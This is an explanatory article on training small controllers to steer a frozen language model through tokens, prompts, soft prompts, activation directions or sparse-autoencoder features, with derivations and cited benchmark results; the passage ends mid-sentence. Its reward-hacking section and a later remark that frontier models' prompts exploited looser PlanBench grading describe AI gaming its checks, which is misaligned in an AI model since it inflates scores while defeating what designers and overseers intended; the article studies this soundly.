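# Choosing the control interface for learned policies that steer language models

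## What a controller can act on in a language model

A large language model is a neural network that continues text one small piece, or token, at a time. Developers usually change its behaviour by training it further, which alters its weights, the billions of numbers that determine what it computes. They can also leave the weights alone and train a second system, often far smaller, to act on the model while it runs. The fixed model is called the *base model*, the second system is the *controller*, and whatever the controller may change is its *control interface*. Research has focused on five interfaces: the tokens the model outputs, the prompt it receives, "soft" prompts made of learned vectors instead of words, directions in the model's internal activations, and interpretable features, which are directions from a labelled dictionary.

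Mathematics questions make a convenient test case. Suppose the base model is Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open-weight chat model from Meta with about eight billion weights. It receives a question, such as the sum of the first 50 odd numbers, and writes some working and a final answer. A checking program compares that answer with the known one (2,500) and returns 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. The controller has to raise the average score over many questions without changing the model's weights. Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) trained steering vectors on almost exactly this task in *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, using a checker named Math-Verify. Each update required 2,048 complete answers, 16 for each of 128 questions. Llama 3.1 8B is small and old by the standards of late 2026, but its dimensions are public and several research groups have steered it.

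### From the question to the next token

A program called a tokenizer first cuts the question into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each one its number in a fixed vocabulary. Llama 3.1 8B's vocabulary has 128,256 entries, according to a configuration file on Hugging Face, which Meta's report, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), rounds to 128,000. The model's embedding matrix then turns each token's number into a vector of 4,096 numbers.

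That vector is the start of the *residual stream*, the running vector that the model keeps at every token position. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, and each of them takes the stream as input and adds something to it. *On Large Language Models' Hallucination with Regard to Known Facts* (2024) writes the update for an earlier Llama model of the same depth and width as

$$x^{l} = x^{l-1} + a^{l} + m^{l}$$

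where $x^{l}$ is the stream after layer $l$. The term $a^{l}$ comes from attention, which brings in information from earlier positions, and $m^{l}$ comes from a feed-forward network (an MLP) that works on each position separately. Since the layers communicate by addition, an outsider can join in by adding one more vector.

After the last layer, the model computes a score, called a logit, for every token $i$ in the vocabulary. In *CSV-Decode* (2025), the logit is $\ell_i = \langle W_i, h \rangle + b_i$, where $h$ is the final vector at the last position and $W_i$ is a stored vector for token $i$. Llama models leave out the constant $b_i$. Softmax turns the logits into probabilities. The model then samples one token, appends it to the text and runs again, so a 500-token answer takes 500 runs.

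The five interfaces act at different points along that path. A controller that writes prompts acts before the tokenizer, by adding ordinary words to the question. A soft prompt enters one step later, as extra vectors of 4,096 numbers alongside the question's embeddings, and these vectors need not match any row of the embedding matrix. A direction enters between layers, where the controller replaces $x$ with $x + s$. Features enter in the same place but restrict which $s$ the controller may use. Control over output tokens comes last, once the logits exist. For example, *Steering Language Models Before They Speak* (An, Park and colleagues, 2026) adds a constant to the logits of favoured tokens within a shortlist of likely ones. The favoured tokens are chosen from word counts in labelled text, without training, but a learned controller can adjust the same logits.

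These interfaces overlap more than the diagram suggests. Adding a vector $s$ after the last layer changes each logit by $\langle W_i, s \rangle$ (ignoring a normalization step), so it gives every token a fixed bonus or penalty. Sinii and colleagues found that their last-layer vector for Llama mostly made the answer more likely to begin with "Step". The model also improved when they removed the vector and put "Step" after each question instead. A direction, an output-token controller or a prompt could therefore each produce this small change in behaviour.

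### Features and sparse autoencoders

A single number in the residual stream rarely corresponds to anything a person would recognise. One explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that the model represents more concepts than it has dimensions, by giving each concept its own direction and using only a few at once. A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that tries to undo this packing. In the basic version that He, Shu and colleagues (2024), in *Llama Scope*, describe, an encoder turns the stream $x$ into a long list of activations and a decoder rebuilds $x$ from them:

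$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{enc}x + b^{enc}), \qquad \hat{x} = W^{dec}f(x) + b^{dec}$$

ReLU sets negative values to zero. Training rewards an accurate reconstruction and penalises large activations, and the penalty pushes most entries of $f(x)$ to zero. He et al. use a variant that keeps only the few largest entries. Each entry is a *feature*, and the matching column of $W^{dec}$ is its direction. To find out what a feature stands for, researchers read the passages that activate it and write a short label.

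He et al. trained 256 of these autoencoders on Llama 3.1 8B, covering four places in each of the 32 layers at two dictionary sizes. The smaller dictionary has 32,768 features, eight times the number of dimensions in the stream, and the larger has 131,072. They used the model from before Meta's instruction training, so a controller for the Instruct version in the running example would use a dictionary trained on slightly different weights.

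Steering with a feature means adding its direction back into the stream. Cho, Wu and Koshiyama (2026), in *Control Reinforcement Learning*, use $\tilde{x} = x + c\,d_j$, where $d_j$ is the direction of feature $j$. Their controller picks $j$ at each token, but they compute the strength $c$ beforehand from training examples that the model got right. A feature controller of this kind is therefore a direction controller limited to a fixed set of directions and a fixed strength.

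### How a controller learns

In reinforcement learning, the *state* is what the controller observes, the *action* is what it does in response, and the *policy* is the rule for choosing an action given the state. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) defines a policy as a function from states to probabilities over actions. A *rollout* is one complete run, here from question to final answer, and the *reward* is the score the run receives at the end.

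In the mathematics task, the state and the actions depend on the interface. For a controller that writes prompts, the state is the question and the prompt is the only action. The base model then produces its whole answer without intervention. For the feature controller of Cho and colleagues, the state is the residual stream at one layer, and the controller takes one action per token, so a 500-token answer contains 500 actions. They acknowledge that this state is only a partial view, because the controller doesn't see the other layers, but they treat it as sufficient because it works well enough in practice.

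The usual training method is the policy gradient. The controller acts at random according to its current probabilities, the checker scores the rollouts, and an update makes actions from good rollouts more likely and actions from bad ones less likely. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, write the estimated direction of the update as

$$\hat{g} = \hat{\mathbb{E}}\left[\hat{A}\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\right]$$

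Here $\theta$ denotes the controller's parameters, $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ is the probability the controller gave to the action it took, and the advantage $\hat{A}$ is the reward minus a baseline. Suppose 4 of 16 attempts at a question succeed and the baseline is the average reward over all 16, which is 0.25. Each success then has an advantage of 0.75 and each failure has an advantage of −0.25. If all 16 fail, every advantage is zero and the controller learns nothing from the question.

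Two refinements of this method are widely used. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), from the same paper by Schulman and colleagues, compares the new probability of an action with the old one and removes the incentive to push their ratio outside a narrow band, typically 0.8 to 1.2. On seven simulated robot tasks, scored so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1, PPO averaged 0.82 with this clipping and −0.39 without it. PPO also normally trains a critic, a separate network that predicts the reward from the state. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) has no critic. It samples a group of answers to the same question, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, and divides by the standard deviation, which in the example above gives 1.73 for a success and −0.58 for a failure. When the checker scores only the final answer, every token in that answer gets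 the same advantage, regardless of how much it contributed.

The critic is typically as large as the policy, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), so dropping it, as GRPO does, saves a lot of memory when the controller is a language model that writes prompts, but almost none when it is a two-layer network that chooses features. Cho and colleagues keep PPO's critic and use its predictions to work out whether a failure came from a poor choice of feature or a poor estimate of the reward. With either algorithm, developers often add a penalty on the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from where they started. According to Lambert, the penalty is meant to let the reward rise without over-optimization.

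Training a controller can require more access to the base model than running it does. The formula needs only the gradient of the controller's own log-probability. A controller that picks from a list (of tokens, words or features) can supply that gradient from its own network, so the base model only has to return scores. A learned vector has no probabilities to adjust, so Sinii and colleagues treat the steered base model as the policy and compute how each number in the vector changes the probability of the tokens the model produced. This requires backpropagating through the frozen layers. A controller could avoid this by sampling its vectors from a normal distribution around a learned mean, as the robot controllers of Schulman and colleagues do with their movements, but it would then have to search a 4,096-dimensional space by trial and error.

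### Static settings and policies

Much of the published work on learned steering involves no choice at run time. Sinii and colleagues learn a vector for a layer and add the same vector throughout every answer to every question. More recently, *Learning to Steer, Steering to See* (2026) keeps the model frozen and, by default, trains one vector at each of layers 5 to 20. Both interventions are static, meaning that an observer could write them down before the question arrives. A learned prompt that goes in front of every question is also static, even if it was learned through reinforcement learning.

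A policy, by contrast, chooses based on the question or the current token. Cho and colleagues say that the rival steering methods they cite produce only static or per-prompt outputs, though they grant that some of these match or beat their own method on accuracy with less compute. A static setting can therefore be effective, and its effect can still vary with the text. The last-layer vector for Llama never changes, but it has most of its effect at the first generated token, because the same change to the logits can produce a large or small shift in probability after softmax, depending on which other tokens were likely at that position.

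A static setting cannot turn off partway through an answer. When the model always took its most likely token, the bare word "Step" worked better than the last-layer vector. Sinii and colleagues suggest that the vector helped at the first token but kept disturbing the answer afterward. A policy could in principle have learned to switch the vector off. Good results from a static vector are evidence that the residual stream is a powerful place to intervene, but they don't show whether a controller can learn *when* to intervene there, which is a harder problem.

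### Size and access

The table describes one action at each interface for Llama 3.1 8B. The 20-token length for prompts and soft prompts is only an example.

| Interface | What one action looks like | How often | Size of one action | Access needed to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output tokens | Choose the next token, or shift its probability | Every generated token | About 17 bits | Token probabilities |
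| Prompts | Write a 20-token instruction | Once per question, or once for all questions if static | About 340 bits | Text only |
| Soft prompts | Place 20 learned vectors in the input | Once per question, or once for all if static | 81,920 numbers | Internals (the input embeddings) |
| Directions | Add one vector to the residual stream at one layer | Every token, or one fixed vector if static | 4,096 numbers | Internals |
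| Features | Pick one feature at one layer | Every generated token | 15 bits | Internals, and a sparse autoencoder for that layer |

A choice among $N$ options carries $\log_2 N$ bits. Choosing one of 128,256 tokens therefore carries 16.97 bits, and choosing twenty in a row carries 339. The smaller Llama Scope dictionary has $2^{15}$ features, so choosing one carries 15 bits. The larger has $2^{17}$, so choosing a feature carries 17 bits, almost the same as choosing a token. Vectors have no bit count until someone fixes their precision. At 16 bits per number, a direction takes 65,536 bits to store, but a great many of the possible vectors would have indistinguishable effects.

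How often a controller acts matters as much as how many bits each action carries. Over a 500-token answer, a token controller's choices total about 8,500 bits and a feature controller's about 7,500. A prompt writer's choices total 340 bits, all made before the answer begins. In practice the token figure is usually lower, because a sensible controller stays close to the tokens that are likely under the base model. With a shortlist of 50 candidates, each choice carries 5.6 bits. These figures don't measure the range of behaviour an interface can produce, because the base model determines what each action leads to.

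The access each interface requires, listed in the access column, often determines which one a developer can use. A developer who uses a model through a commercial service can send it text and read the reply, and may see probabilities for a few top tokens. To use soft prompts, directions or features, the developer must run the model on their own machines or have the provider's cooperation. These interfaces also tie the controller to one model, or at best to its close relatives, because a vector of 4,096 numbers has no meaning in a network with a different width.

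### Reward hacking and the basis for comparison

The checker's 0 or 1 is a *proxy reward*, a stand-in that a program can compute for the *true reward*. The true reward is the score the designers would use if they could measure it, which in the mathematics task might include credit for sound working that a student could follow. Suppose the base model matches the reference answer slightly more often when it skips the working and guesses, and a controller learns to make it do this. The proxy reward then rises while the true reward falls, which is called *reward hacking*.

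Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition of reward hacking. They call a proxy unhackable if raising its expected value can never lower the expected true reward. They proved that, across all policies that may act at random, two reward functions can meet this condition only if one of them is constant, and a constant reward is useless as a target. Almost every proxy is therefore hackable, so the definition does little to help decide whether a particular controller has gone wrong. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) supplies a threshold by comparing the trained policy with a reference policy. In its traffic example, the proxy is the average speed of all vehicles, and the self-driving cars learn to block the on-ramps so that the motorway flows freely. This counts as hacking because the true reward ends up below what ordinary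 human drivers achieve. For a controller, the obvious reference policy is the base model with the controller switched off.

The choice among the five interfaces turns on four questions.

- How many trials does the controller need? Each trial costs a full answer from the base model and a score, and outside mathematics the score may have to come from a person.
- What behaviour can it produce? No amount of training helps if the interface cannot bring about the answer that earns the reward.
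- How does the interface affect reward hacking? A controller with a free hand has more ways to raise the proxy at the expense of what its designers wanted.
- How well can people audit it, that is, find out from the record of its actions what it did and with what effect? If they cannot, a controller that has learned to cheat may look the same as one that has learned to help.

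## The case for choosing output tokens

The argument for output tokens is that a controller should act directly on the model's token choices, either by reweighting the base model's next-token probabilities or by inserting its own tokens. In the mathematics task, the checker receives only the finished text, so prompts, soft prompts and directions can raise the reward only by changing those choices. They do this through layers of computation that the controller doesn't govern.

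The best evidence that a few token choices can be enough comes from models trained with ordinary reinforcement learning on their weights. *Sparse but Critical* (Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team, 2026) compared Qwen2.5-32B with two versions of it trained this way. At more than 98% of token positions in one version, and 83% in the other, the next-token probabilities had barely changed. The team then generated answers with the original model, substituting the trained model's token only where the two models' predictions differed by more than a threshold. With the first version, about 38 substitutions per answer (under 4% of the tokens) raised accuracy on the AIME 2024 competition problems from 8% to over 25%, matching the trained model. With the second, stronger version, about 280 substitutions raised accuracy from 8% to over 44%. Most of the substituted tokens were already among the original model's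 top three choices.

A token controller would therefore need to make only a few changes, most of them modest. But it might not be able to find them, because the rule for where to substitute tokens relied on access to the trained model.

### The best policy under a divergence penalty

Suppose the base model gives token $y$ the probability $p(y)$, and $Q(y)$ is the expected future reward if the controller picks $y$. A controller that cared only about $Q$ would always take the top-scoring token, however strange the resulting text. The usual objective therefore subtracts a penalty for KL divergence from the base model, with weight $\beta$:

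$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\,Q(y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{p(y)}$$

To find the best $\pi$, define a candidate

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{p(y)\,e^{Q(y)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_y p(y)\,e^{Q(y)/\beta}$$

Taking logarithms gives $Q(y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y)}{p(y)} + \beta\log Z$. Putting this into $J$ cancels $p$ and leaves

$$J(\pi) = \beta\log Z \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi^*(y)}$$

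The remaining sum is the KL divergence of $\pi$ from $\pi^*$. It is never negative, and it equals zero only when the two are identical, so $\pi^*$ is the unique best policy. In other words, the controller should multiply each base probability by $e^{Q/\beta}$ and rescale. (Some authors put the constant in the numerator, so that a larger value means stronger steering.)

Suppose the base model is asked for the sum of the first 50 odd numbers and has begun its answer with "The sum is 50". A squared sign would lead to the right answer, 2,500. A multiplication sign might lead to 50 × 50, which is also right, or to 50 × 51, which is the sum of the first 50 *even* numbers. The base probabilities and $Q$ values below are invented.

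| Next token | Base probability | $Q$ | New probability, $\beta = 1$ | New probability, $\beta = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| × | 0.60 | 0.4 | 0.51 | 0.013 |
| ² | 0.30 | 0.9 | 0.42 | 0.986 |
| + | 0.10 | 0.2 | 0.07 | 0.0003 |

At $\beta = 1$ the three products are $0.6e^{0.4} = 0.895$, $0.3e^{0.9} = 0.738$ and $0.1e^{0.2} = 0.122$, and dividing each by their total of 1.755 gives the fourth column. Expected reward rises from 0.53 to 0.60, with a divergence of 0.03. At $\beta = 0.1$ expected reward reaches 0.89, but the divergence is 1.12. With rewards between 0 and 1, steering can change the odds between two tokens by a factor of at most $e^{1/\beta}$, which is 2.7 at $\beta = 1$ and about 22,000 at $\beta = 0.1$.

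### What Q has to predict

The value of a token depends on how the rest of the answer is written. *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (Mudgal, Lee and colleagues, 2023), which proves a version of the result above, defines $Q$ as the average reward when the *base model* finishes the answer alone. But the controller will also act on the tokens that follow.

*Q♯* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example of how a controller can go wrong by relying on the base model's average reward. The left branch always earns 0.1. On the right branch, the base model earns a reward of 1 in 5% of attempts and 0 otherwise, for an average of 0.05. A controller using these averages goes left, and does so more reliably as $\beta$ shrinks. But a controller that goes right can steer again at the next step and earn the reward of 1.

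The derivation already contains the correction. The best achievable value of $J$ at any position is $\beta\log Z$, so that is what the token leading to the position is worth. Working backward from the end of the answer, where $Q$ is simply the reward $R$, gives

$$Q(y) = \beta \log \mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}\left[e^{R/\beta} \mid y\right]$$

For the right branch at $\beta = 0.1$ this comes to 0.70, compared with 0.1 for the left. The formula also makes $Q$ fairly easy to learn, because it depends only on what the base model would do unaided, so the target stays fixed while the controller improves. With a reward of 0 or 1, the controller only has to predict, for each partial answer, the probability that the base model would complete it correctly.

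Zhou and colleagues trained a one-billion-parameter Llama model to make that prediction. To generate training data, they had the steered model write up to a random point and the unsteered base model finish, then scored the result with the checker. Every position after the handover became a training example labeled with that score. They then retrained the model and repeated the process, and two rounds were enough. Using all those positions, instead of only the handover point, raised accuracy on MATH competition validation problems from 64.5% to 67.4%. At run time, the small model gives each candidate token a score $Q$, and a program multiplies the token's base probability by $e^{Q/\beta}$ and draws the next token from the rescaled distribution.

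Their results for Llama 3.1 8B, the model in the running example, cover MATH and the easier GSM8K set of school word problems:

| Method | GSM8K accuracy | GSM8K divergence | MATH accuracy | MATH divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 82.9% | – | 43.9% | – |
| Controlled decoding (simple average) | 84.5% | 7.43 | 45.3% | 26.8 |
| Zhou and colleagues | 85.1% | 3.67 | 46.7% | 8.69 |

The corrected $Q$ performs better while moving about half as far from the base model on GSM8K and a third as far on MATH. A model of the same size, one billion parameters, also raised the MATH score of Llama 3.1 70B from 60.6% to 63.1%. These gains are small. When the researchers used their small model only to pick the best of eight complete answers, the 8B model scored 54.0% on MATH, whether or not those answers were steered. Steering has the advantage of needing only one answer.

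### Controlled decoding, proxy-tuning and what followed

Mudgal and colleagues had run into a similar limit in 2023. They trained a scorer for partial answers on a small model from Google's PaLM 2 family, and it worked with other PaLM 2 models without retraining. But steering one token at a time did little to make replies more helpful and harmless. They did better by sampling several candidate blocks of a few dozen tokens and keeping the highest-scoring one. When the reward was reply length, choosing among six candidates per block did about as well as choosing among 50 complete replies. Later work, such as Zhou and colleagues' correction, has mostly tried to improve the scores. *Evolutionary Guided Decoding* (2025) does this by refining its value estimates iteratively.

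Proxy-tuning does without an explicit $Q$. Liu, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Tuning Language Models by Proxy*, took a small model in two versions, before and after tuning, and added the difference between their logits to those of a large untuned model:

$$\ell_{\text{steered}} = \ell_{\text{large}} + (\ell_{\text{small, tuned}} - \ell_{\text{small, untuned}})$$

If the small model's tuning had reached the optimum of the penalised objective above, the bracket would equal $Q/\beta$ plus a constant, so the pair of small models acts as a value function without separate training. With two 7B versions of Llama 2 guiding the 70B base model, the method closed 88% of the gap to Meta's tuned 70B chat model, averaged over five tests. It was weakest on arithmetic, where it raised GSM8K accuracy from 9.6% to 32.0%, well short of the chat model's 51.8%.

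Later papers apply this method to reasoning. In *Logit Arithmetic Elicits Long Reasoning Capabilities Without Training* (2025), a 1.5B reasoning model guides a frozen 32B model and improves its performance by a relative 21.5%. *ProxyThinker* (2025) uses the same subtraction to transfer reasoning habits from a small visual model to a larger one. The original method required all the models to share a vocabulary. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (2025) removes this restriction by working with bytes. In that paper, a pair of 1B OLMo 2 models steers Llama 3.1 8B, and the combination outperforms both Llama alone and the small tuned model.

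### Steering some tokens and leaving the rest

If only a few token choices matter, steering all of them may do harm. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* by applying value guidance only where the base model was uncertain, measured by the entropy of its next-token probabilities. Across Qwen3 and Llama 3 models, the best results usually came from steering between 20% and 80% of tokens. Steering about 20% generally matched picking the best of eight full answers, with roughly a quarter of the computation. When they steered every token and increased the steering strength, Qwen3's scores on general instructions fell.

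They also changed how the value model learns. Training it to predict the same final reward from every partial answer had left its scores nearly uniform after the first few tokens. They instead required only the *average* prediction over an answer to match the reward, which let the values differ from token to token. On prompts that ask for harmful content, steering every token with the original value model raised Qwen3-1.7B's safety score from −6.5 to 13.0, and steering with the new one raised it to 16.3. The safety scores came from a reward model in the same series as the one used for training, so it may share some of that model's blind spots, but a check with GPT-4o showed similar trends.

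Other controllers adjust how randomly the model samples tokens instead of choosing the tokens themselves. In *Learning Adaptive LLM Decoding*, Su, Ye and colleagues (2026) trained a policy to set a frozen model's sampling temperature, which controls this randomness, at each token. On MATH, this improved accuracy by up to 10.2% over the best fixed setting under the same token budget.

A learned controller may be unnecessary for controlling style. The word-count method of An and colleagues hit the target reading level 85% of the time on Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 37% for prompting. But they used the version of the model without instruction training, which makes prompting look worse than it would in practice.

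### Advantages and costs

A token controller has both the base model's probability distribution and its own at every step, so it can compute the divergence between them exactly at each token and stop or weaken the steering when the total passes a limit. It can also choose any distribution, whereas a direction added just before the output layer can produce only some of them, as *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (2026) points out. Proxy-tuning and value guidance need only output probabilities from the base model, although some controllers, including that of Su and colleagues, also read its hidden states.

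When a controller acts on output tokens, a log can list every token whose probability it changed and by how much. Liu and colleagues used these changes to show that proxy-tuning mainly affects reasoning and style. In arithmetic answers, it raised the probability of chosen tokens by 0.131 on average to the left of an equals sign, where the model sets up the calculation, but by 0.056 to the right. Even a complete record can be hard to interpret. When the Qwen team put the original model's tokens back into about 5% of positions in a trained model's answers, accuracy on AIME 2024 fell from 25.5% to the original model's level, yet most of the replacements looked reasonable to a human reader.

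The main drawback is the number of decisions, since each takes extra computation and the checker scores none of them separately. Su and colleagues' token-level policy only chose temperatures, but they still couldn't train it stably until they removed questions with very sparse or noisy rewards and ignored positions where the base model already gave one token more than 95% probability. If correct answers are rare enough, varying one token at a time may never produce one, which is a main argument for adding directions instead.

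Limited access to token probabilities can rule out this interface for most tasks. When Liu and colleagues tried proxy-tuning on GPT-3.5, OpenAI's service returned probabilities for only the top five tokens and could not continue a partly written answer. They could therefore test only multiple-choice questions with one-letter answers, where accuracy rose from 54.2% to 56.5%.

### Training the base model's own weights

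Reinforcement learning on the base model's weights is the usual baseline for all five interfaces, and it is easily confused with choosing output tokens because the state, the action (the next token) and the reward are the same. With the same KL penalty, the best policy $\pi^*$ is also the same. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (Brown, Wells and colleagues, 2025) uses token-level $Q$ values to train the model itself, and shows that this method is in a certain sense equivalent to a version of PPO. Weight training builds the result into the model, while a controller recomputes it at every token and leaves the model unchanged.

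Some methods train the language model along with the controller. In Yang, Zhang and colleagues' *Guided-RLVR* (2026), a small network acts at the ends of sentences where the model is uncertain, picks a token such as "Wait" and raises its probability to 0.5. The method then trains the network and the model on the resulting answers. It beat the strongest rival training method by 1.1 to 2.8 points on average, but the network had also learned beforehand from another model's reasoning, which the rivals had not. The gain is evidence that inserted tokens help a model explore during training, but it is weak evidence of what a controller could do with a frozen model.

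Too few studies compare the two approaches directly. On a toy path-finding task, Zhou and colleagues found that value guidance corrected a bad shortcut in the base model almost perfectly, while standard reinforcement learning on the weights never did. Their main mathematics results, though, compare steering only with controlled decoding and the unsteered model. A model with trained weights runs faster than a steered one because it needs no extra computation during generation, but a controller is easier to adjust. The success probabilities that Zhou and colleagues' small model predicts don't depend on $\beta$, so an operator can strengthen, weaken or switch off the steering without retraining anything.

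## The case for writing prompts and advice

A controller that writes ordinary language needs only the base model's replies, so it works with commercial services that hide most token probabilities. Proxy-tuning could handle only one-letter answers on those services. Supporters add that text written for one model can help another, and that people can read what the controller wrote. In the mathematics task, a controller might read the question about odd numbers and add the sentence "The first n odd numbers sum to n squared" before the base model starts its answer. A controller that writes a new message for each question, as in this example, is called an *adviser*, while other controllers write one prompt and reuse it for every question.

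### Learning from replies alone

The policy gradient needs log-probabilities only from the controller, so a developer can estimate it by sending text to the base model and scoring the reply. The estimate is noisy, though, because good advice sometimes precedes a wrong answer. If a message gives the base model an 80% chance of success, the score of a single reply has a standard deviation of 0.4. Averaging four replies halves that but requires four times as many calls to the base model.

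Li, Peng and colleagues (2023) built an early controller of this kind in *Guiding Large Language Models via Directional Stimulus Prompting*. They trained T5, a small language model with 220 million or 750 million parameters, to write a short hint for each input, such as keywords for a summary. They trained it first on supervised examples and then with reinforcement learning (PPO). With only 80 training dialogues from MultiWOZ, a collection of conversations about bookings and travel, ChatGPT's combined score rose from 68.4 to 82.8 after the supervised stage and to 96.7 after reinforcement learning.

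They also trained a controller to write the opening phrase for arithmetic problems. With fourteen handwritten phrases, including "Let's think step by step", the InstructGPT model's accuracy on the MultiArith test ranged from 42.8% to 81.2%. A controller trained only to imitate the successful phrases reached 75.2%, and reinforcement learning raised it to 84.0%. The best fixed phrase, found by automatic search, scored 81.6%, which is six fewer correct answers than the controller on the 250 test questions.

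### Training an adviser

Asawa, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *How to Train Your Advisor*, dropped the supervised start and the fixed formats for hints. Their method, Advisor Models, repeats four steps:

1. A small open-weight model, such as Qwen2.5 7B, reads the question and samples several pieces of advice.
2. The base model receives the question with one piece of advice and answers it. This happens separately for each piece.
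3. A program scores each answer.
4. GRPO compares the scores within the group and makes the more successful advice more likely.

In a three-step variant, the base model drafts an answer, the adviser comments on the draft, and the base model revises it. Asawa and colleagues found that checking an existing draft was easier for the adviser to learn on tax problems. This variant doubles the calls to the base model at run time, but developers can generate the drafts for training questions once and reuse them. For longer tasks, the adviser can write again after every few actions.

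The researchers trained with cheap base models and then gave the same advisers to stronger ones without retraining.

| Task and measure | Base model in training | Alone | Untrained adviser | Trained adviser | Transfer to a stronger model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax problems, accuracy | GPT-4.1 mini | 64.8% | 52.0% | 76.8% | GPT-5.2: 67.2% to 85.6% |
| Kalamang to English, chrF score | GPT-4o mini | 33.1 | 33.2 | 45.8 | GPT-5: 46.2 to 47.8 |
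| Software repair, average steps | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 19.1 | 13.7 | 14.4 | Gemini 3 Pro: 31.7 to 26.3 |

For the tax problems, the model had to compute a person's refund or amount owed from their financial details and the filing instructions. The adviser used the three-step variant, with 75 training questions and a small test set of 25, all from the easiest level. Each test question is worth four points, so the scores in the table must be averages over repeated runs. Advice from the untrained adviser lowered GPT-4.1 mini's score by nearly 13 points, and Asawa and colleagues conclude that poor revision advice can do harm. GEPA, a program that improves a shared prompt by analyzing the model's attempts, reached 58.4%, also below the unaided model.

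Kalamang is a language with very little written material. A human expert scored 51.6 on chrF, which measures how closely a translation's character sequences match a reference. GPT-5 started much closer to that score than GPT-4o mini did, which may explain why it gained so little.

In the software task, an agent repaired faults in a Python library and received advice every five actions. The reward was zero for a failed repair and otherwise rose from 0.5 towards 1 as the number of steps fell:

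$$R = 0.5 + 0.5 \cdot \frac{40 - \text{steps}}{40}$$

The untrained adviser saved steps but lowered the share of solved issues from 61.2% to 52.6%. Training brought that share back to 61.2% and kept most of the savings. One example suggests how. Before training, the adviser wrote a speculative repair plan with sample code. Afterwards, it told the agent to search the files for the word "statistics", which was the name of the faulty property. With Gemini 3 Pro, steps fell by 17%, again with no loss of solved issues. (The paper's abstract has 24.6% for Gemini 3 Pro, but that percentage matches the Gemini 2.5 Flash result.)

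On MATH-500, a set of competition problems close to the running example, a Qwen2.5 7B adviser produced no significant gain for GPT-4o mini after 20 passes through the training data. Asawa and colleagues attribute this to GPT-4o mini's existing knowledge of the subject, which left the adviser with nothing to add. Training the base model directly also works better when its weights are available. On Kalamang, a 3B adviser raised a 7B model from 31.2 to 39.0, about 70% of the gain from reinforcement learning on the 7B model itself, which reached 42.4.

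### One prompt from ten traces

The adviser in these experiments must run alongside the base model on every question. In *RLPE*, Singhal, Maamari and Tambwekar (2026) trained a controller that runs only before deployment. The controller, a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model, reads ten traces, each containing a question, the base model's reasoning and reply, the grade, and the correct answer, and then writes one prompt for the whole benchmark.

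During training, the base model (gpt-oss-20b at low reasoning effort) answers the same ten questions again with the new prompt, and its accuracy is the controller's reward. GRPO compares eight prompts for each set of traces. A full run tries 12,800 prompts, which means grading about 128,000 answers, and takes 9 to 14 hours on five GPUs. The base model gets many questions right or wrong regardless of the prompt, and the controller would learn nothing from them, so Singhal and colleagues kept only training questions on which known good prompts had beaten known weak ones.

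Three controllers, trained separately on Enigmata (puzzles), BIG-Bench Extra Hard (multi-step reasoning) and PlanBench (stacking blocks), were all tested on JustLogic, a set of deduction problems that none had seen. Each result for a prompt-writing model is the average accuracy of ten prompts.

| Benchmark | Baseline prompt | Untrained 9B writer | Trained 9B writer | gpt-5.6-sol | claude-opus-5 |
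|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enigmata | 34.8% | 40.3% | 51.6% | 44.8% | 41.4% |
| BIG-Bench Extra Hard | 15.3% | 19.7% | 27.5% | 23.0% | 22.2% |
| PlanBench | 5.2% | 22.3% | 46.6% | 43.5% | 58.1% |
| JustLogic | 48.4% | 50.0% | 53.0–54.4% | 59.6% | 55.4% |

The small trained writer beat both frontier models on the first two benchmarks. It also beat GEPA and TextGrad, another prompt optimizer, although both optimizers used gpt-5.6-sol and could use a full validation set to choose their best prompt. On PlanBench, it lost to claude-opus-5 by a clear margin and to GEPA (50.8%) and TextGrad (51.5%) by smaller ones. On JustLogic, GEPA scored highest, at 65.5%.

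PlanBench was a slightly unfair test because Singhal and colleagues trained their writer on a version that accepted any valid plan, then tested it on one that accepted only the shortest. They switched after finding that the frontier models' prompts openly exploited the looser grading. The ranking was much the same on both versions, so the mismatch probably doesn't explain the loss.

The low reasoning setting may explain much of the gains. Singhal and colleagues deliberately chose training benchmarks on which more reasoning effort raised accuracy by roughly 10 to 15 points or more. One training prompt they reproduce contains instructions not to guess, to show every intermediate step and to do a final check. An operator might get part of the same benefit by turning up the effort setting, though the answers would be longer. This explanation would also fit the null result on MATH-500 if GPT-4o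 mini already wrote out its working there.

The trained writer was also good at revising prompts, although it had not been trained to do so. When every model revised the same weak Enigmata prompts, the trained writer's revisions added 9.6 points, compared with 2.8 for gpt-5.6-sol and 2.0 for claude-opus-5. Revising its own prompts added less than three points, so repeating the process soon yields little.

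### When the adviser should stay silent

An adviser that comments at every step will sometimes interrupt a model that was about to succeed. In *ADVISD*, Agrawal, Cui and colleagues (2026) let the adviser choose whether to give advice before each of the base model's responses. If it returns a fixed marker for "no advice", the base model sees only its normal input. They trained Qwen3-8B to advise Gemini 3.7 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on tasks that require a series of calls to software tools.

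A single reward at the end of such a task doesn't reveal which piece of advice mattered. AdviSD therefore adds a second source of learning to GRPO. After an imperfect attempt, another language model reviews the record and flags up to five decisions where the adviser should have written something else, or nothing. Some of these corrections concern advice that made no difference. To filter them out, the adviser estimates how likely the base model's recorded response $y$, which has $T$ tokens, was with and without the advice $a$:

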